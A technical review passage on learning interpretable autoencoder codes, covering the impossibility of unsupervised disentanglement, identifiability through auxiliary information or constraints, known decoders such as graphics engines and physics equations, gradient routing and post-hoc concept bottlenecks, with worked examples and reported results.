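In a simple example, two factors are already spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rotation is by 45 degrees. The pair (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) on the bell curves, (0.91, 0.91) after the rotation and (0.82, 0.82) when mapped back to the range 0 to 1. Raising only the second factor, to 0.9, changes the result to (0.50, 0.97), so both new coordinates move.

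Suppose one program draws blocks from a size and a brightness. Another starts with two mixtures of those values and recovers the size and brightness before rendering each image. The two programs produce identical collections of images, so a learner that sees only the images must return the same code for both. That code mixes the factors of at least one program.

An invertible change to the code never affects reconstruction, but it generally alters the distribution of the codes, so a penalty on that distribution could detect it. The maps in this theorem preserve the distribution, so such a penalty can't detect them. The mixed factors are exactly as independent as the originals, with a total correlation of zero.

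The theorem still allows a method to tend toward one of the two codes. Rolínek and colleagues showed that a VAE does so because of its independent noise. But this tendency is fixed in advance, so it leads to the right factors only if the data happen to suit it. Locatello and colleagues call such tendencies inductive biases and conclude that disentanglement needs them in both the method and the data. Their proof covers independent factors, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

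People also disagree about which factors are the right ones. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021) point out in *Where and What?* that one can describe a colour by its red, green and blue components or by its hue, saturation and brightness. Both descriptions are readable, and a model trained without labels cannot determine which one its user wants.

### Training 12,000 models

A problem that is impossible in general can still be easy on the data people care about, so Locatello and colleagues also tested whether this one was. They ran six methods, including the β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on seven datasets of mostly synthetic images. They trained each method with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds, using the same network architecture throughout. They scored the trained models with six metrics, including MIG and DCI Disentanglement.

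The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one, and no method was consistently best.

The penalties made the entries of the randomly drawn codes less correlated. However, researchers normally discard the noise after training and use the means as the code, and correlations between the means generally increased with stronger regularisation. DIP-VAE-I was the exception, because it penalises those correlations directly.

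Results varied widely between runs, and Locatello and colleagues found no dependable way to pick out the good ones without labels. Reconstruction error, the KL term and total correlation had no consistent relationship with disentanglement. They also tried choosing settings on a labelled dataset and using them on another. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model 59.3% of the time when the metric stayed the same, and 54.9% when the metric changed too. Even when only the random seed changed, the figure was 80.7%.

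Disentangled codes also did not reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues urge caution about this result because few of the models were well disentangled. The study also covered only one type of architecture and a code length of 10, so it does not rule out a better method. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the paper, adds that the metrics differ systematically and do not always agree on which codes are disentangled.

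Zhu and colleagues later made some progress on choosing models without labels. They assumed that changes people find natural are also visually simple. In one test, a code had separate entries for wall colour and floor colour. Changing either entry alone altered the image less, as measured by an image-recognition network, than changing both together along a rotated axis. They used this idea to rank 1,800 of the 2019 models. The ranking had a correlation of 0.49 with MIG and 0.44 with DCI Disentanglement, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

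These figures rose to 0.66 and 0.72 among models with more than four active entries. The restriction was needed because a model that ignores some factors can also produce simple changes. These results are evidence that a bias towards visual simplicity can help, but they don't apply to data that people cannot see, such as the activations of a language model.

### Extra information about the factors

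The theorem applies to a learner that has only a collection of separate inputs. Extra information, such as a label, the time of each measurement or the camera that took each picture, can make it possible to distinguish the disentangled representation from entangled ones that fit the inputs equally well. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) describes such auxiliary variables as a natural way to restore identifiability and credits the approach to work by Khemakhem and colleagues in 2020.

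For example, suppose there are two cameras. Size has variance 4 and brightness has variance 1 in pictures from the first camera, and the variances are reversed in pictures from the second. Over all the pictures, both have variance 2.5, so PCA has no preferred axes, and the code rotated by 45 degrees has uncorrelated entries. Within each camera's pictures, though, the rotated entries are correlated, with a covariance of 1.5 for one camera and −1.5 for the other. A model that requires independent entries for each camera separately can therefore reject the rotated code. The camera label doesn't record size or brightness, and it helps only because their variances change differently from one camera to the other. If the two factors had equal variances in each camera's pictures, the label would not help.

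Paired examples give a more direct way to choose between the readable code and the rotated one. If we photograph a block twice and change only the lighting, a code that lists size and brightness changes in one entry, say from (2, 1) to (2, 2), while the rotated code changes in both, from (0.71, 2.12) to (0, 2.83). A penalty on the number of entries that change would therefore favour the readable axes. However, somebody has to know that only one factor changed, and factors that always change together stay mixed.

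With a few labels, people can also specify which factors they want. If the only uncertainty is a rotation of a two-number code, a single block of known size and brightness fixes the angle. Nonlinear mixing can require many more labelled examples, and people must have thought of the factors first. Kim and Mnih object that labels are expensive and sometimes inconsistent, and can omit factors that people find hard to identify. Labels also raise the question of how much else in the data a code shaped by named concepts still describes.

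### Constraints on the code and the decoder

Another response is to limit the forms the code can take. Hsu and colleagues (2023) used quantized codes, in which each entry can take only certain values. This rules out ordinary rotation. For example, if each entry must be 0 or 1, a 45-degree rotation would send (1, 1) to (0, 1.41), which is not allowed.

Quantization still allows some mixed codes. In the four-image example, the first entry could hold the shape while the second is 0 if the shape and colour values match and 1 if they differ. All four codes remain equally common and the decoder can recover both factors, but the second entry alone carries no information about either, so the MIG is 0.5. Whether training avoids such a code depends on which functions the networks learn most easily, which is again an inductive bias.

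Simon and colleagues constrain the decoder instead. They require that changing different factors moves the output in perpendicular directions, a property that a VAE's noise happens to encourage. They prove that this identifies the factors, up to their order and a rescaling of each one, if certain other conditions hold. The factors may be statistically dependent, but every combination of their values must be possible. For example, altitude and temperature are correlated, but a heated room can exist on a mountain. If the factors are independent and their range is unlimited, at most one may be Gaussian, which excludes the plain rotated Gaussian.

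The proof also needs a technical condition on how the factors interact. Right angles would not be enough without the requirement about combinations. For example, one can describe a ball's position on a field by its distances along two sides, or by its distance and direction from a point, and the axes meet at right angles in both systems.

This theorem is compatible with the impossibility result, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge. Locatello and colleagues ruled out disentanglement without assumptions about the data, and the right-angle condition is such an assumption. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on whether real factors satisfy that condition. Like PCA, the method cannot recover two causes that act in directions 60 degrees apart. Simon and colleagues reply that acting in separate directions is part of what makes something a distinct concept, but this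 treats the condition as a matter of definition instead of something to check in the data.

Their experiments fit the theory. They trained 720 models on artificial data that met the conditions, with three, six or nine factors. Models without the constraint fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors, while constrained models often recovered them almost perfectly, whether or not the factors were dependent. The researchers also repeated the earlier test of a VAE's noise by letting a β-VAE use a more flexible distribution over codes. Its MIG fell from 0.107 to 0.044 on dSprites and from 0.228 to 0.062 on 3DShapes, a set of rendered scenes.

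Those figures also show that the benchmark results are far from conclusive. Even β-TCVAE, the best of the standard methods in the comparison, had a MIG of only 0.178 on dSprites, a dataset of plain white shapes. On 3DShapes, the β-VAE averaged 0.228 across ten random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.179.

### Plain autoencoders with a rotation afterwards

In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) trained a plain autoencoder with weight decay (an L2 penalty) instead of a VAE, then applied independent component analysis (ICA) to its code. ICA rotates the code to make its entries as independent as possible, using their departures from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). If two factors are spread evenly over a square, rotation moves the corners, and ICA can use this to find the original axes. ICA cannot find the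 axes of a round Gaussian cloud, because the cloud has no corners.

They use the term statistical identifiability for the kind discussed so far, where retraining gives the same code. Structural identifiability also requires that code to match the factors that produced the data. For statistical identifiability, they proved that a decoder that does not stretch or squeeze distances much leaves little uncertainty beyond a rotation. Structural identifiability also needs perfect reconstruction, independent factors that do not follow a bell curve, and a data-generating process that also causes little distortion.

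The table gives averages over four image datasets. Modularity measures how close each entry comes to encoding only one factor, explicitness measures how completely the code captures the factors, and compactness measures how close each factor comes to staying in one entry.

| Method | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Plain autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
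| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

A rotation after training thus improved modularity more than a specialised loss, though the VAEs kept each factor in fewer entries. On MPI3D, however, the only one of the four datasets made of real photographs, β-TCVAE had the higher modularity, 0.51 against 0.44. Nelson and colleagues used labels to select the best version of each model, so all the scores are best-case, and the problem of choosing a model without labels remains. The comparison leaves out quantized autoencoders.

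ICA resolved less of the uncertainty in large pretrained networks. Nelson and colleagues compared separately trained copies of the same model and measured how much of the mismatch ICA removed, as a share of what the best possible rotation removed. That share was nearly 60% for masked autoencoders but only 25% for Pythia-160M, a small language model.

They also applied the method to OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. Differences between laboratory batches can hide the biological effects in such images, and nobody has a full list of the factors. They tested whether a classifier could detect that researchers had disrupted a particular gene, using plates of cells it had not seen. The classifier was built from decision trees, which use one entry of the code at a time, so its performance depends on the choice of axes. For the gene MTOR, it scored 0.705 with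 ICA and 0.679 with a random rotation of the same code, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ICA gave the highest score for all six genes, 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the random rotation.

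## Replacing the encoder or decoder with a function people understand

The most direct way to make an autoencoder explainable is to keep the reconstruction loss and replace either the encoder or the decoder with a function people already understand. Suppose the decoder is a program that draws a circle from a radius and position. The encoder can then lower the loss only by outputting a radius and position that make the program draw the right circle.

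Unlike a trained decoder, a fixed one cannot learn to undo changes to the code. If the encoder doubled every radius, a fixed decoder that draws circles would draw them twice as large, and the loss would rise. The code remains ambiguous only where different codes give the same output, such as two positions for a circle hidden behind something else.

### A graphics engine as the decoder

In *Neural Scene De-rendering*, Jiajun Wu, Joshua Tenenbaum and Pushmeet Kohli used graphics software as the decoder. The code is a list of objects with properties such as category, position and pose. The autoencoder processes an image in four steps:

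1. One network picks out 100 regions that might contain an object.
2. Another network decides whether each region does contain one and, if so, predicts its properties.
3. The system removes duplicates and puts the remaining objects in a list.
4. The graphics engine draws the listed objects, and training compares the drawing with the original image.

Neural networks normally learn from gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Most graphics engines do not provide gradients, so the encoder outputs probabilities for possible codes. The system draws several codes for each image, renders them and makes the ones with lower error more likely. This method is called REINFORCE.

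This needs no labels in principle, but Wu and colleagues found that training on reconstruction alone was infeasible, partly because there were too many possible codes to search. They had to start with some images whose true object lists they knew. The table shows the percentage of errors on clip-art scenes and on images from the game Minecraft.

| Training | Clip art: code values | Clip art: pixels | Minecraft: code values | Minecraft: pixels |
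|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 44.2 | 23.8 | 32.1 | 7.7 |
| Labels and reconstruction | 45.1 | 22.4 | 28.8 | 5.7 |
| Same, plus a final search for better codes | 42.7 | 21.6 | 26.4 | 5.1 |
| Labels for 10% of images, then reconstruction alone | 45.2 | 22.0 | 30.1 | 7.6 |

On the clip art, adding the reconstruction loss made the pictures slightly better and the codes slightly worse. On Minecraft, the best version got about 95% of the pixels right but only 74% of the code values. The scoring explains part of this gap, because large objects dominate the pixel count and a position counts as correct only if it falls in the right one of 20 intervals. Even so, a reader who trusted the code because the picture looked right would often be misled.

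The method also needs an accurate renderer for the scenes. *3D-Aware Scene Manipulation via Inverse Graphics* (2018) argues that the method cannot generalise to a new environment. *Re-Thinking Inverse Graphics With Large Language Models* (2024) explores whether language models' broad generalisation can carry over to inverse graphics.

### Equations of motion as the decoder

If the decoder is a simple formula, gradients are easy to calculate and training may need no labels at all. Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Autoencoder-Based Vehicle Trajectory Prediction with an Interpretable Latent Space*, took this approach to predict where a car on a motorway will go. The encoder sees three seconds of traffic, and the decoder must produce the car's path over the next five seconds, so the target is the future path instead of the input. The decoder consists of two equations:

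forward distance = v₀t + ½at²

sideways distance = m[S(kτ) − S(kτ₀)]

Here v₀ is the car's current speed, S is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and τ is the time measured from the middle of the five seconds, starting at τ₀ = −2.5. The code has three entries: the acceleration a, the size and direction of the sideways movement m, and its sharpness k.

For comparison, the researchers attached a neural decoder to the same encoder design. With either decoder, 95% of the sideways errors were below about 2.85 metres. The version with the readable code was only slightly less accurate than the neural one, and it had 30,020 trainable parameters in total, compared with 214,613.

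Neumeier and colleagues also checked the codes by fitting the sideways equation directly to the paths the cars actually took. They compared a variational autoencoder with a plain one, both using the equations as the decoder. The two autoencoders had similar prediction errors, but the plain version's estimates of m were biased and had larger errors. When the researchers used the codes to classify manoeuvres, the plain version recognised 58% of the cars that stayed in their lane and the variational version recognised 79%, but the plain version was better at recognising lane changes.

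Different values of m and k can also produce nearly the same path, because the path of a gently drifting car depends almost entirely on their product. The paths from a code with m = 8 and k = 0.1 and a code with m = 4 and k = 0.2 stay within 2 centimetres of each other for the whole five seconds.

### A known calculation as the target for the encoder

Di Clemente and colleagues kept neural networks for both halves of their neutron star autoencoder but trained the encoder to imitate a known calculation. The input consists of four numbers that describe how pressure depends on density in the star's matter (its equation of state), plus the density at the centre. From these, the Tolman–Oppenheimer–Volkoff (TOV) equations, which balance gravity against pressure, determine the star's mass and radius. A related equation gives its tidal deformability. The researchers solved the equations in advance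 and used the answers as targets for the code. The total loss is

L = L_rec + 100 L_TOV + L_C + 0.1 L_ΛC + L_b

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| L_rec | Errors in the five rebuilt inputs |
| L_TOV | Differences between the code and the calculated mass, radius, tidal deformability and compactness |
| L_C | A ratio of mass to radius that differs from the correct compactness |
| L_ΛC | A tidal deformability that departs from an empirical formula based on compactness |
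| L_b | Outputs outside the physically allowed range |

The targets have the largest weight, so the meaning of the code comes mainly from supervision. The researchers plot the accuracy but give no overall error figure. The encoder's masses and radii closely followed the calculated curve for DD2, a published equation of state. The researchers call the result for another, WFF1, "far from being perfect", although the extra physics terms improved the encoder's radii for intermediate-mass stars.

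The decoder has a harder task because it must recover five inputs from a code with only three independent quantities. The code has four entries, but one of them, compactness, is just mass divided by radius. Different equations of state can therefore produce the same star. Di Clemente and colleagues deal with this by running the decoder many times with random parts switched off and reporting the spread of the answers. They applied this method to GW170817, a neutron star merger that gravitational-wave detectors observed in 2017. Their estimate agreed well with that of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations except at high densities, where the event provides little information.

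### Learning the equation together with the code

Sometimes nobody knows the right equation. Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, trained an autoencoder to find one. Both halves are neural networks, but the code must change over time according to a short differential equation, which training discovers using a method called sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy). The combined loss is

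L = ‖x − g(z)‖² + w₁‖ẋ − G Θ(z)Ξ‖² + w₂‖Fẋ − Θ(z)Ξ‖² + w₃‖Ξ‖₁

Here z = f(x) is the code, and a dot means a rate of change. Θ(z) is a list of candidate terms, such as z₁ and z₁z₂, and Ξ holds their coefficients, so Θ(z)Ξ is the equation's prediction of how fast the code changes. The matrices F and G convert rates of change from the input to the code and back. The four parts of the loss penalize errors in the reconstruction, errors in the input's rate of change, errors in the code's rate of change, and large coefficients. At regular intervals, training permanently deletes any term whose coefficient is below 0.1.

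The main test used the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables and seven terms, which the researchers converted into 128 measurements. The autoencoder they selected had an FVE above 0.9999. Its equations also had seven terms but looked different from the originals. They matched after the researchers rescaled the variables and shifted one of them, with 27.7, for example, in place of the original 28. It helped that the researchers knew which equations they were looking for. The test therefore verified an expected concept, which Wetzel and colleagues distinguish from discovering a new one.

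Results also varied between runs. Only two of ten runs produced models with seven terms, and five produced models with 15 or more. The models with the lowest error had ten terms, so choosing by error would have led to the wrong equations. Champion and colleagues chose the shortest model instead. In a test on simulated pendulum video, five of ten runs produced the right equation.

The method needs nearly noise-free data because noise makes rates of change hard to estimate. *Bayesian autoencoders for data-driven discovery of coordinates, governing equations and fundamental constants* (2022) tries to address the original method's limitations with Bayesian statistics, and *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) adds a denoising step.

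### Rules from decision trees

A decision tree sorts inputs by applying a series of tests, such as whether a measurement is above 2.7, until each input reaches an endpoint called a leaf. *AutoEncoder by Forest* (Feng and Zhou, 2017) uses many trees as an encoder. An input's code lists the leaf it reaches in each tree. Since only one path leads to each leaf, the leaf stands for a rule, and the decoder combines the rules from all the trees. The table adapts an example from the paper.

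| | First number | Second number | Colour | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 0 to 2.7 | at least 1.5 | not red | yes |
| Tree 2 | at least 0.5 | below 2 | green | any |
| Tree 3 | below 1.6 | below 8 | any | yes |
| Combined | 0.5 to 1.6 | 1.5 to 2 | green | yes |

The original input must lie within the combined limits, and the decoder picks a value from each interval. With 1,000 trees that split the data at random, the average squared error on handwritten digits was 6.9, compared with 164 for the best neural autoencoder in the study.

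However, adding trees makes the rules much harder to read. These trees were about 70 questions deep on average, so the code for one digit stands for roughly 70,000 conditions. The combined rule is shorter, but it still gives a lower and an upper limit for each of the image's 784 pixels. A single statement such as "pixel 300 is between 40 and 45" is easy to understand, but the full list is a slightly blurred copy of the image. More trees narrow the intervals, which improves the reconstruction but also brings the code closer to a copy.

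Later versions gave up some of this readability. Alecsa (2023), in *OF-AE*, used trees that split on weighted sums of many measurements, so each condition is harder to interpret. Vu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoding Random Forests*, point out that the combined limits need twice as many numbers as the input. They compress the data by recording how often pairs of inputs share a leaf and turning these similarities into a few coordinates. Their method had the best average reconstruction on 12 of 20 datasets, compared with four neural autoencoders, but its code is made of abstract coordinates instead of rules.

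### Converting a trained autoencoder

An engineer can also convert an autoencoder that has already been trained. Suppose h is a known function that could serve as the new decoder:

1. Encode many inputs with the old encoder f, and decode the results with the old decoder g.
2. Train a small translator t that turns each old code z into inputs for h, so that h(t(z)) matches g(z).
3. Use f followed by t as the new encoder and h as the new decoder.
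4. Measure the FVE of the old and new pairs on fresh data. The drop shows how much was lost in the swap.
5. Either accept the loss or add a residual, a learned part of the code and decoder that supplies whatever h leaves out.

One can instead replace the encoder by fitting a function that predicts the old codes from known measurements of each input, and keep the old decoder. Vu and colleagues describe how to fit a tree-based decoder to any valid encoder. For each question in a tree, they generate artificial inputs, encode them, and look for a question about the code that sorts them the same way.

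Suppose an autoencoder compresses one-second recordings of sine waves into two numbers. A wave with amplitude 2 and frequency 3 has the code (5, −1), and one with amplitude 1 and frequency 3 has the code (4, −2). The known decoder is A sin(2πFt), where A is the amplitude and F the frequency. If the other codes follow the same pattern, the translator should learn that A is half the sum of the two numbers and F is half their difference.

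Even this simple fit can go wrong. If the translator starts with the correct amplitude of 2 but a frequency of 5 instead of 3, the first training step lowers the amplitude and raises the frequency, moving both away from their correct values. The engineer can avoid this by counting the peaks in a few waves to label their frequencies and training on those labels first, much as Wu and colleagues started with labelled scenes.

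Suppose each recording also contains an overtone with a quarter of the main wave's amplitude. The new decoder can't reproduce the overtone as the old one could, so the swap loses about 6% of the signal's power (its average squared value). The engineer has to decide whether the overtone matters.

### Trade-offs, wrong equations and residuals

Even with the right equation, the data may not determine the code. In the first hundredth of a second, a wave with amplitude 2 and frequency 3 rises to 0.375, and one with amplitude 3 and frequency 2 rises to 0.376. One can therefore recover little more than the product of amplitude and frequency from a very short recording. A longer recording would separate them. If more data are not available, one can report a range of codes, as Di Clemente and colleagues do for equations of state.

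A wrong equation is more dangerous, because it can produce a code that is readable, precise and repeatable but false. Suppose a sine-wave decoder is fitted to a square wave that jumps between 1 and −1. The best-fitting sine wave has an amplitude of 1.27, so every successful training run would give that value as the code, even though the signal never exceeds 1.

Defenders of known decoders can reply that the reconstruction error at least serves as a warning, since the sine wave misses 19% of the square wave's power. Neumeier and colleagues suggest checking the code as well. For instance, a system could reject a prediction with a sideways movement m greater than 8, which is unrealistic in normal motorway driving. Such checks would still miss wrong values that are plausible.

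Adding a residual improves the reconstruction but can remove the warning. If the residual is flexible enough, the autoencoder can rebuild the square wave perfectly with an amplitude of 1.27 and a residual that supplies the sharp corners, or with an amplitude of 0 and a residual that contains the whole wave. The reconstruction loss is zero in both cases, so the amplitude is arbitrary again.

*Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling* (2021) proposes extra loss terms that keep the physical part of such a model working properly. A simple version penalises the residual's power, which is 0.19 when the amplitude is 1.27 and 1 when the amplitude is 0. This makes the sine wave account for as much of the signal as possible, but its amplitude is still 1.27.

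It may be safer to limit what the residual encodes. *3D-Aware Scene Manipulation via Inverse Graphics* describes street scenes using readable values for the shape and pose of each car, and a learned code for its colour and texture. A person can read where a car is and which way it faces, but can't interpret the learned code.

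## Tying the latent code to named concepts, 2020 to 2025

A graphics engine can draw a car from a list of properties, but no equation defines a smile. People can label whether a face is smiling, however, and researchers have used such labels to give a latent code its meaning. The results depend on where the labels enter training and how the code represents anything unlabeled.

### An invertible translator

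Esser and colleagues used the kind of invertible map T from the earlier proof about equivalent codes. They froze a trained network, took the code z from one of its layers and trained T to turn z into a code that people can read. To edit an image, a user changes part of T(z), applies T⁻¹ and passes the result to the rest of the frozen network. Without an edit, T⁻¹ cancels T, so the network behaves exactly as before and loses no accuracy.

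T is a neural network made of reversible blocks. Each block splits its input into two halves, h₁ and h₂, and computes

new h₁ = h₁ × s₁(h₂) + t₁(h₂)

new h₂ = h₂ × s₂(new h₁) + t₂(new h₁)

where s₁, t₁, s₂ and t₂ are ordinary networks. Suppose the input is (3, 2), and that s₁ and t₁ return 2 and 1 when given h₂ = 2. The new h₁ is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. If s₂ and t₂ return 0.5 and 4 when given 7, the new h₂ is 2 × 0.5 + 4 = 5. To reverse the block, one feeds the 7 into s₂ and t₂ again, gets 0.5 and 4, and recovers (5 − 4) ÷ 0.5 = 2. The 2 then gives back s₁ and t₁, and (7 − 1) ÷ 2 = 3. The inner networks only ever run forwards, so they can be as complicated as the task requires, provided that s₁ and s₂ never return zero. Esser and colleagues stacked 12 such blocks for a code of 64 numbers, with a fixed shuffle of the entries in each.

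T cannot discard anything, so a code of 64 numbers stays 64 numbers long. T divides them into one group for each named concept, called a factor, and a remainder for everything else. For an autoencoder of coloured handwritten digits, the digit's group had 12 numbers, the colour's had 19, and the remainder had 33, just over half of the translated code.

Pairs of examples define each factor. For the digit factor, the researchers use pairs of images that show the same digit and may differ in everything else. Write a and b for the digit factors of the two images. The loss assumes that b is close to 0.9a and contains the term

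‖b − 0.9a‖² ÷ 0.19

For every other factor, the second image adds only ‖b‖² to the loss, regardless of the first image. If the digit factor were a single number with a = 1, then b = 0.9 would add nothing to the loss and b = −0.9 would add 17. The first image helps to predict the second only in the digit factor, so T can lower the loss by moving whatever the pair have in common into that factor. A further term stops T from shrinking all its outputs towards zero.

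The pairs determine what the factor means, and the person who chose them names it. Esser and colleagues also showed a way to make pairs that saves thousands of labels. A user draws two sketches, such as one with round curves and one with angular ones, and a style-transfer program redraws the training images in both styles. However, "roundness" then means whatever the program changes when it copies the style of the sketches.

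The evidence for the named factors is mostly visual. When the researchers combined the species factor from one animal photograph with the rest of the code from another, the decoded picture showed the first animal's species with the second's gaze direction. They also translated the internal representation of a digit classifier, which was about 97% accurate, into named factors. Random changes to the digit factor altered the classifier's predictions, while changes to the colour factor had almost no effect, which shows that the classifier makes little use of colour.

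The paper's main numerical results measure realism using the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares an image-recognition network's representations of generated and real images. Lower scores are better. On faces, the method scored 20.2, against 30.3 for the best of five alternatives. These scores come from a version of T trained without any pairs, so they provide little evidence about whether a named factor represents the concept it is named after.

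A direction meant to capture one concept can also capture another. In one experiment, researchers found a direction for beards by averaging the difference between faces with and without them, then moved other faces along it. In three of the four examples they printed, the person's apparent gender also changed. Beards and gender are correlated in the photographs, and the examples used to define the direction did not separate them.

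### Routing the error by label

Labels can also shape a code without appearing in the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of the gradients on their way back through the network, depending on the label of the example. Where an entry of the code has the value v, the network passes on

m × v + (1 − m) × stop(v)

where stop(v) equals v but transmits no gradient. The result is v whether m is 1 or 0, so the output never changes. If m is 0, however, the error cannot alter the encoder by way of that entry.

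One of the method's developers used it to build a variational autoencoder of handwritten digits with a ten-number code. For a picture of a 7, only the entry assigned to 7 had m = 1, and the other nine transmitted no error. The loss was the usual one for a variational autoencoder, with no term for the label. After training, the encoder received pictures without labels, and the largest entry in its code was the one assigned to the correct digit 92.58% of the time. The reconstructions were not very good, and it took several training runs to get a model that behaved well.

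A critic objected that this was close to a tautology. The developer had to know the labels to decide where to block the gradient, so the code showed a structure that people had put there. The critic argued that one might as well train ten autoencoders, one for each digit, and stitch them together. The developer replied that nothing in the loss required the matching entry to be the largest, and that he found it somewhat surprising that such a simple change could make the network specialise. The encoder presumably shares some computation between digits, which ten separate autoencoders could not do. The developer agreed that the demonstration had no practical use.

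Another experiment by Cloud and colleagues shows that labels do not impose a structure as easily as the critic suggests, although the critic is right that the method discovered nothing about digits. They gave an autoencoder a 32-number code, routed the digits 0–4 to the top half and 5–9 to the bottom half, and added penalties on the size of the code's entries and on correlations between the halves. To find out what the bottom half contained, they trained a separate test decoder to rebuild all ten digits from those 16 numbers alone. The table gives the test decoder's average error per pixel.

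| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routing only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing only, with a separate main decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Neither, and only on pictures of 5–9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With routing and penalties together, the bottom half held information about the digits 5–9 and almost none about the others. Surprisingly, the last row shows that an autoencoder never trained on the digits 0–4 encoded them as well as the digits it was trained on, because all the digits share strokes and curves. Combining autoencoders trained on different digits would therefore not have kept the digits apart. Cloud and colleagues call the separation "unnatural" for this kind of data, and they needed heavy penalties to get it.

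Routing controls which examples train an entry, but it does not fully determine what the entry comes to represent. In the ten-number autoencoder, the decoder still receives all ten values, so it can use the other nine when it draws a 7. The 92.58% is based only on which entry is largest, so the others may not be empty. Cloud and colleagues found a similar spread in a language model when they routed the word "California" to a single number in the activations of several layers. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that number included Oregon, Colorado and Texas. Raising the number made the model write about California, but the number did not represent California alone.

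### A concept bottleneck inside an image generator

The most direct approach is a concept bottleneck, which trains entries of the code to match concepts people named in advance. The first concept bottleneck models, from 2020, were classifiers. One part of the network predicted concepts such as wing colour, and another predicted the species of bird from those concepts alone. A version for image generation followed in 2024, but researchers had to train the whole generator from scratch on labelled photographs.

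Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, instead insert a small autoencoder between two parts of a frozen, pretrained generator. The first part turns random noise into an activation w, and the second part, g₂, turns w into an image x. The autoencoder's encoder E computes the code c = E(w), and its decoder D rebuilds the activation as w′ = D(c), which g₂ turns into an image x′.

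For faces, the code has two numbers for each of eight yes-or-no concepts, such as "smiling" and "not smiling". A further 40 numbers have no label, since eight concepts are far too few to rebuild a face. The labels come from another network, M, which looks at the generated image and states which concepts it shows. Training uses three kinds of loss:

| Loss | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
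| Reconstruction | ‖w − w′‖² + ‖x − x′‖² | The rebuilt activation and image match the originals |
| Concept alignment | H(M(x), c) | The named entries agree with M's labels |
| Intervention | H(y\*, M(x\*)) + H(y\*, E(w\*)) | After an edit, both M and the encoder find the edited concept |

H is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability of the right answer falls. For the intervention loss, training swaps the two numbers of a randomly chosen concept, so that "smiling" becomes "not smiling". The decoder turns the edited code into an activation w\*, and g₂ turns that into the image x\*. The target y\* is M's original list of labels with that one concept changed.

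The first two losses cannot ensure that such edits work, because they only involve codes that the encoder itself produced. Suppose a named entry s is 1 for a smile and −1 otherwise, and an unlabelled entry u always equals s in those codes. A decoder could base the mouth on s, on u or on 2s − u. All three equal 1 for a smiling face, so the reconstruction is the same and s is correctly labelled in each case. If a user then changes s to −1 and leaves u at 1, the three values become −1, 1 and −3. Only the first decoder removes the smile. The second leaves the mouth unchanged, and the third uses a value far outside the range in training. The intervention loss distinguishes these decoders by decoding edited codes during training. It also discourages unlabelled entries from duplicating a named concept, because they stay the same when the concept is edited.

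### How well the bottleneck worked

Kulkarni and colleagues measured concept accuracy as the share of the code's labels that agreed with a separate classifier. They measured steerability by editing the code to add a concept to images that lacked it, then counting how often the classifier found it. The table compares the method with the 2024 generator and with a variant that has no decoder. The first two rows are for a generator of small face images, and the last two are for StyleGAN2, which generates larger ones.

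| | 2024 method | Concept-bottleneck autoencoder | Variant without a decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | not reported | 86.56% | 87.65% |
| Steerability | 25.60% | 47.34% | 51.14% |
| FID | 9.10 | 9.52 | 7.65 (edited images) |
| Training time (GPU hours) | 50 | 14 | 6 |

Kulkarni and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier method's steerability from the published code, so the figure for it is the one originally reported. The new method nearly doubled that figure, but more than half of its edits still failed. On small images of birds, it did slightly worse than the earlier method, at 19.9% against 21.3%. It also reduced image quality more. The autoencoder worsened StyleGAN2's FID of 7.66 by almost 2 points, while the 2024 method added only 0.1 to the FID of its own base model.

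In a user study, people looked at about 100 images per concept for each method and clicked on those that matched a word. They agreed with the code 86.35% of the time about smiling and 94.06% about gender. Gender was among the easiest concepts to read from the code but among the hardest to change by editing it. People saw a smile in 77.27% of the images edited to add one, but they saw a woman in only 17.73% of those edited from male to female.

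The intervention loss mattered less than one would expect from the argument for it. When M was CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, working from the concept names alone, the loss raised steerability from 6.51% to 20.61%. When M was a classifier trained on labelled faces, steerability rose only from 38.68% to 40.27%. With good labels, the decoder apparently used most of the named entries it was ever going to use even without the loss. Kulkarni and colleagues also point out that steerability does not account for unintended changes. An edit meant to add a smile counts as a success if the smile appears, even if the hair also changes colour.

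The variant without a decoder, called a concept controller, is trained only to predict M's labels from w. To add a smile, it searches for a small change to w that switches its prediction to "smiling", and g₂ generates the image from the changed w. The full autoencoder can run the same search using its encoder but not its decoder, and then reaches 61.14% on small faces. The controller steered best in seven of nine combinations of generator and dataset. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) applies both designs to generating molecules.

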